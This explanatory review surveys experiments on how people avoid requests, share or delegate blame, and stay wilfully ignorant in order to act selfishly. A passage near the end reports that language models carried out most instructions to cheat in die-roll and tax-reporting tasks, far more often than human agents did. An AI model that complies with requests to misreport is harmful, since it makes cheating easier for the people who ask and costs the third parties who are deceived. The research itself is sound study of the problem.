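The price of entering a sharing game can change the average gift among the people who enter, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose three people can each either take $10 and go home or enter a game with $10 to divide. Ann likes sharing. Ben would feel obliged to give $1 and Cat would feel obliged to give $5, but neither wants to. Only Ann enters. If the game offers $12 instead, Ben enters too, because he can give $1 and keep $11. Cat would keep only $7, so she stays out. If the game offers $9, only Ann might still enter.

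The result may not carry over to games in which people can take advantage of each other. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2023) point out in *Sorting of trustees* that making such games voluntary can attract both cooperative people and people who hope to exploit them. They describe the experimental results as mixed.

### A flyer on the doorknob

Economists have also studied this kind of avoidance outside the laboratory. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports a 2008 experiment with 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Solicitors went door to door collecting for either a well-liked local children's hospital or a hurricane research centre in North Carolina that few residents knew. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a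 flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

If people like giving, a flyer should make them more likely to be at home and to give. If they give because they find it hard to refuse, a flyer should have the opposite effect, especially when they can prevent the visit by ticking a box. The table shows the results, adjusted for differences between solicitors, dates, towns, times of day and neighbourhoods.

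| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the door, hospital | 41.3% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Answered the door, hurricane centre | 41.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Gave, hospital | 7.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Gave, hurricane centre | 4.5% | 4.6% | 2.7% |

The plain flyer made people less likely to answer the door but did not change how many gave. DellaVigna and colleagues interpret this as some people staying in to give and others staying away to avoid giving, with the two effects offsetting each other. The flyer with an opt-out box reduced giving by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the hurricane centre. Gifts of $10 or less fell by about half, while larger gifts hardly changed.

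The evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on answering the door. The adjustments matter because the researchers did not run every version of the visit in every period. Before the adjustments, giving to the hospital was slightly higher with the box than without a flyer. Even after the adjustments, the fall in giving is clearly significant only when the two charities are combined.

Only one household in the whole experiment donated by post or online, so people don't seem to have avoided the solicitor just because they dislike strangers at the door and would rather give some other way. About one household in ten ticked the box even though a solicitor could see it, so they weren't simply hiding their refusal, as people did in the dictator experiment. Refusing in advance on paper seems to be much easier than refusing someone standing at the door.

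### What it costs to say no

DellaVigna and colleagues put a dollar figure on this discomfort by comparing how much people avoid a fundraiser with how much effort they make to be home for a paid survey. They offered other households nothing, $5 or $10 to complete a short survey. When a flyer announced a five-minute survey, raising the pay from nothing to $10 increased the share of people who answered the door by 5 to 6 percentage points.

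In their model, a person who answers the door and gives g dollars gets the following utility, compared with not being there:

k · ln((Γ + g)/Γ) − g − S · (10 − g)

Here k is how much the person cares about the charity, and Γ determines how quickly the pleasure of giving wears off. The last term is social pressure, which costs the person S for every dollar their gift falls short of $10, and nothing for gifts of $10 or more. For the hospital, the estimates are about 10.6 for Γ and 0.375 for S, so giving nothing costs $3.75. For the hurricane centre, giving nothing costs $1.44, though that estimate is much less certain.

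Someone whose k for the hospital is 12.6 would give about $2 without any pressure, and be slightly better off for giving. When a solicitor is at the door, each extra dollar they give also relieves 37.5 cents of pressure, so they give about $9.56. That leaves them roughly $1.63 worse off than if they had been out, but refusing would have left them $3.75 worse off. This person cares enough about the hospital to give without pressure, but still has a reason to avoid the visit.

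An estimated 75 percent of the hospital's donors would have given something without social pressure, but only 52 percent were better off for having met the solicitor. For the hurricane centre, the figures were 85 and 53 percent. So roughly half of the donors would have preferred that nobody came, and many of those would still have given a smaller amount without that pressure.

Counting visits where nobody answered, the average visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off and raised 72 cents, or 24 cents after paying the solicitor. The hospital would have to do about $4.50 worth of good with each dollar it kept to make up for the households' losses. The average visit for the hurricane centre left a household only 44 cents worse off, because people found it easier to refuse, but the donations did not cover the solicitors' wages.

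In the model, adding the opt-out box reduces households' average loss from the hospital's campaign to 56 cents and raises the hospital's net takings to 29 cents per household, partly because solicitors spend less time on people who don't want to see them. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that everyone feels the same pressure from a given charity. They also describe only one kind of giving. DellaVigna and colleagues note that the same households probably gave to other charities, perhaps for different reasons.

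### Two doors and a bell

A fundraiser outside a shop is easier to refuse than one on the doorstep, because people can keep walking. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) studied a supermarket near Boston over four days in December 2009. Salvation Army bell ringers stood at one or both of its main doors. Sometimes they only rang the bell and avoided eye contact. At other times they looked at each passer-by, wished them a merry Christmas and said "Please give today."

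Shoppers did almost nothing to avoid the silent bell ringers. When there was a ringer at only one door, speaking rather than staying silent increased the number of givers by 55 percent and the money raised by 69 percent, but it also reduced the number of people using that door by about a third.

Andreoni and colleagues discovered too late that shoppers in their experiment could also use a third door, around the corner through a recycling area. Nobody had counted the people using it, so the researchers had to infer most of the avoidance from the drop in traffic at the two main doors. They also had only 16 blocks of time to compare. In 2013 they went back and counted shoppers at the same times of day, on the same weekdays, with no bell ringers. Traffic hardly varied between the corresponding blocks, so it is unlikely that the ringers who spoke had just been there at quiet times.

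Most of the people who avoided the request do not seem to have been reluctant givers, who would have given if asked. If they had been, a speaking ringer at one door, whom shoppers could easily avoid, should have had fewer givers than when another ringer stood at the second door. She had slightly more, 11.5 in 23 minutes compared with 9.9, though the difference could be chance. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most avoiders would have refused and were sparing themselves the discomfort of saying no.

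Avoiding the ringer meant walking about 70 extra feet, which took 16 seconds, worth about 8 cents at local wages. Most people did not make the detour, so passing the ringer presumably cost them less than 8 cents, far less than the $3.75 estimated for refusing on the doorstep. The methods are too different for a direct comparison, but it's plausible that saying no to someone on your doorstep is much harder than walking past them outside a shop. Andreoni and colleagues could not tell whether the campaign made people better off overall. They roughly estimated that refusing and avoiding made up 40 percent of its total cost to shoppers, and donations the rest.

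Andreoni and colleagues describe a replication by Trachtman and colleagues in Anchorage, Alaska, where shoppers also avoided a spoken request, though fewer did so. The solicitors were men selling $1 buttons for a little-known kidney disease charity, and the shop had no hidden third door. Avoidance was relatively common just above freezing but vanished at 0°F, so people wanted to avoid the request, but not enough to spend longer in the cold.

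### What a group of givers contains

Gifts alone don't show who gave willingly. Across the two standard dictator games, 43 of 61 students decided to give something, but 17 of them withdrew the gift when they could leave quietly. The average gift per dictator fell from $2.49 to about $1.54 once leaving was possible, so using the first figure to measure willing generosity would overstate it by more than half.

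In the laboratory, gift size didn't help identify the reluctant givers, because students who stayed had planned to give about as much as students who left. Size was more informative on the doorstep, where it was the small gifts that disappeared when people could avoid being asked. Still, a small gift there might come from someone who is happy to give $5 and no more.

Most of the shoppers who gave seem to have used whichever door was convenient and given if a bell ringer was there, without seeking one out or avoiding one. When the ringers were silent, adding a second one roughly doubled donations. The second would have raised little extra money if most givers had been looking for a ringer, since they would have found the first. If most had been trying to avoid ringers, a single one would have collected very little, which was not the case. These gifts were voluntary, but they are not evidence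 of a strong wish to give.

The same problem affects the experiments on whether giving obeys the axioms. Andreoni and Miller's students divided their tokens consistently, but none of them could leave the game without the other student knowing about it. Their choices show how they wanted to share once they had to decide, but not whether they wanted to be in that position.

### Avoiding a request because it works

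Andreoni and colleagues argue that avoiding a request for money can be a sign that someone cares about whoever needs it. They think a direct request arouses empathy, and that people then either give and feel good or refuse and feel guilty. Someone who knows this about themselves may keep away, much as a person on a diet avoids looking at chocolate cake. A purely selfish person would have no reason to keep away, because they could walk past and feel nothing.

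Their main evidence is that shoppers responded differently when the ringer spoke. A silent ringer gave shoppers the same chance to look generous, to others or to themselves, and the ringer's words added no information about the charity. An earlier laboratory experiment by Andreoni and Rao had consistent results. When dictators could explain themselves and receivers had to stay silent, the dictators nearly always gave nothing and apologised. When everyone had to write both a request and an explanation before learning their role, dictators were much more generous.

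None of this shows that empathy is why people avoid being asked. As Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge, the social pressure model predicts the same behaviour if a spoken request creates more pressure than a bell. And if most avoiders would have refused anyway, they were at most protecting themselves from guilt, not from an impulse to give too much. That guilt might come from concern for people in need or from discomfort at disappointing the person asking.

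Empathy is a poor explanation for why some students took $9 to leave. They had thought about the receiver and decided what to give before they heard that they could leave, so leaving could not spare them from thinking about the receiver. And if sympathy for the receiver had made them want to leave, it should also have made them want to leave in the private game.

If the empathy account applies to door-to-door fundraising, however, it would change what the cost estimates mean. Someone might dread the visit when they read the flyer but be glad to give once the solicitor arrives. DellaVigna and colleagues say their method would then measure the person's preferences at the time of reading the flyer. The $1.10 loss would include the dread but not the later gladness.

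## Do people choose differently when responsibility is shared or delegated?

People feel less obliged to act when somebody else could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A woman who knows what the food bank needs and has been asked to give may still walk on because other passers-by could give. Dana, Weber and Kuang give the example of driving past a stranded motorist and relying on another driver to stop, even if nobody is likely to. Besides the game with hidden payoffs, their 2007 experiment included two games in which dictators knew exactly how each option would affect the recipient but did not have to be solely responsible for the result.

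### When being selfish takes two people

In one of these games, two dictators shared a recipient. If both chose the selfish option, each dictator got $6 and the recipient got $1. If either chose the fair option, all three people got $5. About 65 percent of these dictators chose selfishly, compared with 26 percent of those who decided alone, according to figures collected in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016). Regner also ran both games with other students. In the first round, 5 of 15 dictators chose selfishly when deciding alone, and 12 of 20 did so when deciding in pairs.

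Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on an economics blog, uses ice cream to explain why it is strange for people to choose differently when they share a decision. Bob and Alice each pick vanilla when they choose alone. Now suppose they will both get vanilla unless both ask for chocolate. Either can still get vanilla by asking for it, so it would be surprising if both switched to chocolate.

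The same is true of the dictators. If the other dictator chooses the fair option, everyone gets $5 whatever this dictator does. The choice matters only if the other dictator is selfish, and then being fair costs this dictator $1, costs the other dictator $1 and gives the recipient $4. Let q be the probability that the other dictator is selfish, and suppose that this dictator puts the same weight a on both other people. Choosing selfishly is then better by

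q(1 + a − 4a) = q(1 − 3a)

This is positive when a is below 1/3, however small q is. In the ordinary game the threshold was 1/4, so only people with a between 1/4 and 1/3 have a reason to become selfish. It's hard to believe that 39 percent of dictators were in that narrow range.

Sharing the decision reduces both the average cost of being fair and the average benefit to the recipient. If q is one half, the fair option costs the dictator 50 cents and gives the recipient $2 on average, so helping the recipient by a dollar still costs 25 cents. Fewer people chose the fair option when the decision was shared. If some people choose it mainly because it feels good to have chosen it, sharing should have had the opposite effect, because the choice cost less on average. The more likely explanation is that being selfish felt less bad when somebody else had to agree to it.

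The change in behaviour was large enough to undo the protection that a second dictator should have given the recipient. If two dictators choose independently and each is selfish 26 percent of the time, both are selfish in only 7 percent of pairs. If each is selfish 65 percent of the time, both are selfish in 42 percent of pairs, so the recipient would more often end up with $1 than when a single dictator decided.

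### When one selfish person is enough

In other groups, a single selfish member can cause the harm and nobody can prevent it alone. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by asking people whether they would have a healthy young mouse killed for money. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would normally have gassed all of them. Participants learned this only afterwards, so when they chose, they believed their decision could kill a mouse.

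In a working paper by Falk and Szech (2017), 46.0 percent of the 124 people who decided alone took €10 and let their mouse die. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who took the €10 kept it whatever the others did, but if even one person took it, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the mice died.

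The researchers then replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation, and in groups of eight, if one person took the money, all eight donations were cancelled. Of those who decided alone, 39.7 percent took the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups. None of the 15 groups donated anything.

Unlike the pairs of dictators, people in these groups had a good reason to choose differently than they would alone. Refusing the money still cost €10, but it saved the mice only if the other seven people also refused. If each of them refused 54 percent of the time, as people did when alone, the chance of that was about 1.3 percent. Refusing would then save about 0.11 mice on average, so each mouse saved would cost about €93 instead of €10. A person who would give up €10 but not €93 to save a mouse should refuse the money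 when alone and take it in the group. Their values would be the same in both cases, so they would not need an excuse.

Most people did not think their chances of saving the mice by refusing were that low, though. Half of the participants put the probability that everyone else had refused at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, refusing saves 0.8 mice on average, which makes the price €12.50 per mouse, not much higher than when deciding alone. People's choices were closely related to these beliefs. Of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else in their group had taken the money, only one took it.

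Someone who wants the €10 might persuade themselves that another person will take it anyway, and use that belief as an excuse. To check for this, Falk and Szech paid 87 people outside the charity experiment to predict its results. Their predictions were very similar to the participants' beliefs, so the participants do not seem to have distorted their beliefs much.

People also responded to new information as that calculation would predict. After groups in the charity experiment learned that someone had cancelled the donation, they played again, and the share choosing selfishly rose by 12.5 percentage points, compared with less than one point among people who decided alone. In another version, the eight members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. The first person to choose was about as generous as someone deciding alone. Once anyone had taken the money, almost everyone after them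 took it too, but by then refusing could not help the charity.

About 18 percent of the people who thought they had no chance of saving the mice still turned down the €10. Falk and Szech suggest that these people were following a moral rule against taking part in the killing, whatever the outcome.

### Telling calculation from excuse

Suppose an experimenter knows from Eva's choices on her own that she would give up as much as €80 to save eight mice. In a group of eight people, where all the mice die if anyone takes €10, the value to her of refusing is €80 times the probability that the other seven refuse.

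| Eva's estimate that everyone else will refuse | Value to her of refusing | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €40 | Refuse |
| 25% | €20 | Refuse |
| 5% | €4 | Take the €10 |

If Eva takes the money when her estimate is 5 percent, calculation fully explains her choice. If she takes it at 25 percent, she is accepting €10 for an expected loss that she would normally value at €20. Being in a group must then have at least halved the weight she puts on the mice, which calculation does not explain. An experimenter can also remove the effect of this calculation by making the selfish gain depend on the other person's choice too, as in the experiment with pairs of dictators.

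An observer who sees only Eva's choice in the group doesn't know her estimate or what she would do alone. Even if the observer knew that her estimate was 1 percent, taking the money would show only that she valued the eight mice at less than €1,000, as nearly everyone does. Refusing would show more, because it would mean either that she would pay more than €1,000 to save eight mice or, more plausibly, that she would not take part in killing them even if her choice made no difference to whether they died.

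We can learn less about people's values from their group's result than from their individual choices. The mice were killed in all 16 groups, although 53 of the 128 people had refused.

### Letting a timer decide

In the other 2007 game, a single dictator made the ordinary choice, but with a timer running. If the dictator took too long, a computer picked one of the two options at random. The recipient never learned whether the dictator or the computer had decided. The cut-off came after about four seconds on average, which Dana, Weber and Kuang intended to be ample time for anyone who wanted to choose.

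*Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that the timer nevertheless cut off 7 of the 29 dictators (24 percent). Of the 22 who chose in time, 12 (55 percent) took the $6, compared with 26 percent in the ordinary game.

Somebody who cares only about the outcome has no reason to wait for the computer. In the simple formula, an even chance of each option is worth

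½(6 + a) + ½(5 + 5a) = 5.5 + 3a

This is exactly halfway between the two options, so one of them must be better than waiting unless a is 1/4. Some of the seven may have been slow or undecided, and seven is a small number. But if any of them waited on purpose, they preferred not to make the choice themselves.

The figure of 55 percent excludes the seven dictators who waited. If all seven would otherwise have been fair, leaving them out would by itself raise the share of selfish choices from 26 to about 35 percent. Since the actual share was 55 percent, some of the dictators who chose in time seem to have been more selfish than they would have been without the timer, perhaps because the recipient might blame the computer.

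### Returning a favour

Van der Weele and colleagues used a trust game to test whether people would use the same excuse against someone who had just trusted them. Each player started with 20 units of money, and the experimenters tripled whatever the first player sent to the second. If the first player sent all 20, the second had 80 and could keep everything or return 40, leaving each with 40.

Half of the 256 participants played with the timer and half without it. The timer made almost no difference to the share of second players who kept everything, which Regner reports as 62.5 percent without it and 60.9 percent with it. The timer cut in before people chose in only 2 of 256 decisions, even though letting it run would have given them an even chance of the selfish outcome without choosing it. The participants also played a game in which the first person could take money and the second could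 pay to punish the first, and the timer did not affect punishment either. Van der Weele and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a more stable disposition than generosity in dictator games.

Regner got the opposite result with a trust game closer to the 2007 experiment. The first player could take a safe payoff of 2 each or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 5 each, or 6 for themselves and 1 for the first player. Regner then added different excuses for being selfish.

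| Version of the game | Second players who chose selfishly, first round |
|---|---|
| No excuse | 1 of 16 |
| Selfish outcome needs two second players to choose it | 9 of 20 |
| Timer may decide | 8 of 20 who chose in time |
| Computer may overrule the choice | 6 of 16 |

The timer cut off another four people. When participants swapped roles and played again, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. In that round, only 1 of the 16 people whose choice the computer could overrule chose selfishly. Regner gives more weight to the first round because playing it may have affected what people did in the second. Still, the evidence that excuses weaken reciprocity comes from small groups, and the effect may not hold when repeated.

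Regner suggests that the timer had little effect in the experiment by van der Weele and colleagues because most people were already selfish without it. This may be because returning the favour cost more in their game than in Regner's. In their game, the second player gave up one unit for every unit the first player got back, so returning the money requires a weight of more than 1 in the simple formula. In Regner's game, the first player got four units for each unit the second player gave up, so the weight needs to be only 1/4. People who repay a favour when the cost is high may really want to, whereas a low cost also attracts people who repay mostly because they would feel bad if they didn't. Neither experiment varied the cost, so this is only a possible explanation for their different results.

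### Handing the decision to another person

People can also give up a decision openly. *Self-interest through delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) studied people who could hire an agent to decide how much to share with a recipient. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports that this led to more unfair outcomes than when people decided for themselves. The explanation is that the person who delegates feels less responsible, while the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

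Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether other people accept this excuse. In their experiment, each group had a dictator, a delegate and two recipients. The fair option gave all four people 5 points, and the unfair option gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The dictator could choose one of these or make the delegate choose. Afterwards, one of the recipients could give up 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the others, split among them in any way.

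Recipients could blame only the dictator when the dictator chose the unfair option directly. When the dictator delegated the choice and the delegate chose the unfair option, recipients punished mainly the delegate and almost spared the dictator. Yet the dictator had gained just as much and could have prevented the unfair outcome by choosing fairly.

Bartling and Fischbacher found that, after punishment, dictators earned more on average by delegating than by choosing the unfair option themselves. Before punishment, choosing the unfair option directly paid 9 points. Delegating paid an expected 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points, because about 40 percent of delegates chose the unfair option. Recipients must therefore have taken more than 2.4 points on average from dictators who chose the unfair option themselves.

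Dictators seem to have understood that delegating could protect them from punishment, since they delegated three times as often when recipients could punish them as when recipients could not. When people played ten rounds with changing partners, delegation became more common over time, but recipients did not start to punish dictators more for it.

Some dictators delegated even when nobody could punish them, so fear of punishment cannot explain their choice. They could have picked either option themselves, while delegating gave them only some chance of each. As with the timer, somebody who cares only about the money has no reason to prefer this to choosing directly. These dictators might have wanted to give the delegate a say, or to avoid deciding.

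In another version, the dictator could leave the choice to a die that had a 40 percent chance of picking the unfair outcome. This reduced the dictator's punishment, but delegating to a person reduced it more. Recipients blamed the dictator less when there was another person to blame. The likelihood of an unfair outcome can't explain this difference, because the die and the human delegates were unfair equally often.

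The final outcome therefore may not reflect the dictator's values. Around 60 percent of delegated decisions ended in a fair split, but the delegates chose those splits, and the dictators may have hoped for unfair ones.

### Handing it to a machine

People can also delegate a decision to a machine, and can often tell it what they want without spelling out how to get it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes people more willing to cheat. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and received one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them after giving it one of three kinds of instruction.

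| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | about 75% |
| Picked one of three example datasets to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to tell the machine to make a false report, such as reporting a two as a six. With the dial, they can ask for profit without mentioning a false report. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction was available, and the rates of honesty among them were much the same.

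The exact drop is hard to interpret because the dial had seven settings. If only the setting at the accuracy end counted as honest, a person turning the dial at random would be classified as honest about 14 percent of the time. But Köbis and colleagues found the same main pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the number of settings doesn't account for the pattern.

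In another experiment, people gave an AI instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, similar to the share who cheated by writing rules. Some requests were hard to classify. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

People were no more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask human agents. In a later experiment on declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they asked machines to declare 83 percent of their income and human agents to declare 85 percent.

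The agents' compliance with these requests differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the die-roll experiment. These models cheated less when the instructions explicitly banned misreporting, and newer models may behave differently. But when an agent complies with nearly every request, the same amount of cheating can happen with fewer people willing to cheat.

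People also delegate to machines when they have nothing to gain. Hüholt and Szech (2026, *Trusting machines with morality*) had participants choose between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net for one child, or $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children. The choice did not affect participants' own pay. Depending on their group, they could leave it to another person or to an AI. If they delegated, they would not find out which donation was made.

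In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI. Earlier studies had mostly found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, but those studies often asked about hypothetical cases or decisions that someone else would make. Participants also rated the AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as people talking themselves into trusting the AI to justify handing over the decision. Greed cannot explain why participants wanted to delegate, because nobody could earn more by doing so.

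## Why do people avoid the information?

Greed also can't fully explain why people in the hidden-information game don't look at the payoffs, because too many of them would have given up the dollar if they had looked.

Suppose the man collecting for the food bank also holds out a leaflet about how many local families missed dinner last week, and the woman walks past without reading it. She may suspect that the number would make her feel obliged to give, or she may not want to weigh other people's dinners against her own bills. She may have been looking at her phone, or she may have decided to keep her money whatever the number was. Someone watching would see the same thing in all four cases, but each implies something different about her values.

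### Four reasons not to look

| Reason | If the payoffs were in view | What staying ignorant reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Image concern: wants the $6 without seeming selfish | May choose $5 each, so as not to seem selfish | Cares about seeming generous, and less about the other person than the informed choice suggests |
| Trade-off aversion: does not want to decide between two people's interests | Could choose either option | Little about how much the other person matters to them |
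| Inattention or confusion: misses the button or its purpose | Could choose either option | Almost nothing |
| Indifference: would take the $6 anyway | Takes the $6 | A weight on the other person below 1/4 |

Image concern includes the wish to think well of oneself. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews research on how people protect their beliefs about their own traits and values, partly by avoiding information and decisions. If someone avoids information for this reason, then their generosity when informed was partly a way to keep a good opinion of themselves.

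A person with trade-off aversion may care a lot about the recipient. If they don't look, the $6 option is clearly better and the choice is easy. If they look, they have a 50% chance of having to choose between a dollar for themselves and four for the recipient. Someone who puts a weight of ½ on the recipient's money gains an average of 50 cents from looking. Since they would face the hard choice only half the time, they would stay ignorant only if making it felt worse than losing $1.

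Indifference here means only that the answer would not change what the person does. Someone with a weight of 0.2 would still happily help the recipient if it cost them nothing.

### Looking afterwards, and paying not to look

If people stay ignorant to protect their image, fewer should do so when ignorance can't protect it. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, tested this with the experiment from Grossman's working paper in which some dictators had to commit to a choice for each state before they could learn which one applied. Of these dictators, 26 percent stayed ignorant, compared with 54 percent of those who could look before choosing.

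People who care only about outcomes should look more often before choosing, when the information could help them decide, than afterwards, when it can only satisfy their curiosity. But a dictator who has already committed to taking the $6 at the other person's expense can no longer use ignorance to hide their selfishness from themselves. Among the dictators who had committed in advance, the selfish ones looked about as often as the fair ones.

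Explanations other than image concern are also possible. Writing down a choice for each state makes people think about both, so it might also prevent inattention. In a 2021 version of their paper on the motives for ignorance, Exley and Kessler point out that moving the information to after the decision also changes how the experimenter presents the choice and what the information is worth.

Inattention is a less likely explanation for the results of Grossman and van der Weele's other experiment, in Frankfurt. Some dictators could stay ignorant only by paying €0.50, and four of 33 (12 percent) did. Someone who didn't care about the answer would have looked for free and kept the 50 cents. Cain and Dana independently found a similar minority. But one or two of the four may have misunderstood, and someone who hated making trade-offs would also have had a reason to pay.

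The explanations dictators wrote afterwards point to both guilt and image. When ignorance was free, eleven dictators chose it. Three of them said they didn't want a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid "having to be nice". Recipients also rated a dictator who took the larger payoff in ignorance as more social than one who took it knowing the harm. So ignorance works as an excuse, at least in other people's eyes, even when everyone knows the person chose it. In the published version, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), Grossman and van der Weele argue that ignorance lets people keep believing they would have behaved well if they had known.

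People also use risk as an excuse not to give. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) had participants evaluate risky payoffs for themselves and for a charity. They treated the two kinds of risk very similarly when they were not trading their own money against the charity's. When they were, they became more averse to risk in the charity's payoff and less averse to risk in their own. Confused people would make mistakes in both directions, and completely selfish people would not need to exaggerate the risk. This is good evidence that people look for excuses, but participants had no chance to avoid information, so it doesn't show how much information avoidance is excuse-seeking.

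### What the people who look are like

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, gives another argument that some people avoid the information to have an excuse for acting selfishly. Across the experiments, 55 percent of people who had to know the consequences chose the altruistic option. The share was 7 percentage points higher among people who could avoid knowing but chose to look. Vu argues that if distraction or confusion caused all the ignorance, generous and selfish people would be equally likely to look, and the two shares would be the same.

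The gap is good evidence that inattention alone isn't the explanation, but indifference could produce it even if nobody is looking for an excuse. Selfish people have no use for the information, so they should be less common among those who look.

The size of the gap is more informative. About 40 percent of people stayed ignorant. If they were all indifferent, they would all come from the 45 percent who choose selfishly when informed. The 60 percent who looked would then include every generous person, and about 92 percent of them would be generous, 37 points more than the 55 percent who choose generously when informed. The actual gap is 7 points, much closer to the zero that pure inattention would produce.

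The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many people who stayed ignorant would have been generous if they had known. If 60 percent of people looked and 62 percent of those were generous, then roughly 45 percent of the others would have to be generous when informed for the overall share to reach 55 percent. This assumes that asking for the information doesn't change what people do with it, but it may, because taking the $6 could feel worse after choosing to see the harm. The averages also come from experiments with different designs. Still, people who avoid the information seem to be only a little less generous than people who look.

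Tho Pesch and colleagues object to a different part of the argument. They say that *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues) based its conclusion that selfishness is the main cause of ignorance on the fact that people who stay ignorant choose the selfish option more often. But for someone who hasn't looked, the selfish option is the better one, so a generous person who missed the button would choose it too. This is a strong objection to inferring motives from what ignorant people choose, but it doesn't affect the 7-point gap, which is between two groups who both knew the consequences.

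### Taking the chooser's money out of the game

One way to measure image concern is to remove it and see how many people still avoid the information. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) did this in six studies with 6,421 participants. Some participants played the usual hidden-information game. The control version was the same except that a third person received the chooser's payoff. The participant chose either $6 for one stranger and $1 for another, or $5 for each, and could click to see whether the strangers' interests really conflicted. In most of the studies, the payoffs were a tenth of these amounts.

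Participants in the control version can't act selfishly, so they have no selfishness to hide by staying ignorant. Someone who wants to seem fair can look at the information, choose the fair option and lose nothing. Exley and Kessler therefore attribute only the ignorance that disappears in this version to image concern.

| Study | Ignorant, own money at stake | Ignorant, only others' money at stake | Share of ignorance due to image |
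|---|---|---|---|
| 1, online | 67% | 55% | 19% |
| 2, online | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3, online | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| 4, students, full payoffs | 62% | 41% | 34% |
| 5, online | 65% | 56% | 14% |
| 6, online, full payoffs | 72% | 51% | 29% |

In all six studies, most of the ignorance remained when the chooser had nothing to gain. Image accounted for at most 14 to 34 percent of the ignorance, depending on the study. The 2021 version, which covered only the first four studies, put the range at 19 to 34 percent.

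Researchers had often estimated the motive another way, by comparing how many people stay ignorant with how many choose selfishly when they can see the payoffs. In the first study, 67 percent stayed ignorant, but only about a third chose selfishly when informed. The difference of 34 points seems to represent people who needed an excuse to choose selfishly, in which case image concern would explain half of the ignorance. But some of those people may have missed the information and then been glad of the extra money. The comparison can also miss image concern, because someone who would take the money anyway may still prefer not to see whom it hurts.

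People might pay less attention when none of the money is theirs. To test this, Exley and Kessler gave other participants both payoffs, including the hidden amounts. Fifty-five percent still didn't look, almost the same share as when both payoffs went to strangers.

Those people gave up money by not looking. Without looking, their best choice paid them 90 cents on average. If they looked, they could take $1.00 in one state and $1.10 in the other, an average of $1.05. So more than half of the participants passed up a free click worth 15 cents, about a sixth of what they could expect to earn without it. They can't have been protecting their image or avoiding a conflict between two people, and they probably wanted the money. They had all correctly answered questions testing whether they understood the instructions, but apparently many still didn't see what the click was for or couldn't be bothered.

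Study 3 allows a rough breakdown of the other reasons:

| Version of the game | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|
| Own money at stake | 65% |
| Only other people's money at stake | 52% |
| No conflict between the two strangers either | 45% |
| Participants must also click to look or not to look before choosing | 20% |

In the third version, Exley and Kessler fixed one stranger's payoff at 50 cents, so looking could only help the other stranger, at no cost to anyone. The 7-point drop roughly indicates how many people were avoiding a trade-off or the bad news that they couldn't have the outcome they hoped for. In this study alone, the drop could be due to chance, but with Study 2 added it is 10 points and clearly significant.

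The largest drop in avoidance, 25 points, came from making people decide whether to look before they could choose an option. In the usual layout, participants can skip the information by choosing an option straight away, so they may do it just to save a screen or because they missed the point of looking. Grossman's default experiments showed a similar effect, but the choosers' own money was at stake, so they might have looked at the information because actively choosing ignorance seemed worse. That explanation can't apply when neither payoff goes to the chooser.

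Few of the participants were completely indifferent to other people. When they could see the payoffs and one option gave a stranger more at no cost to anyone, 92 percent chose it. But many did not make the small effort to find out how to help when the payoffs were hidden.

The percentages in these studies probably do not carry over to other settings. Between 62 and 72 percent of participants stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, compared with 40 percent in the meta-analysis. If these participants were unusually inattentive, image would explain a smaller share of their ignorance than of other people's. The size of the stakes may also matter, since people plausibly need less of an excuse to take ten cents from a stranger than to take a dollar. Removing the chooser's own money reduced ignorance by 21 points in the two studies with full payoffs, compared with 9 to 17 points in the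 four studies played for cents. But the estimates are too imprecise to be sure this difference is real, and Exley and Kessler warn against reading much into the exact figures.

### Following the same people

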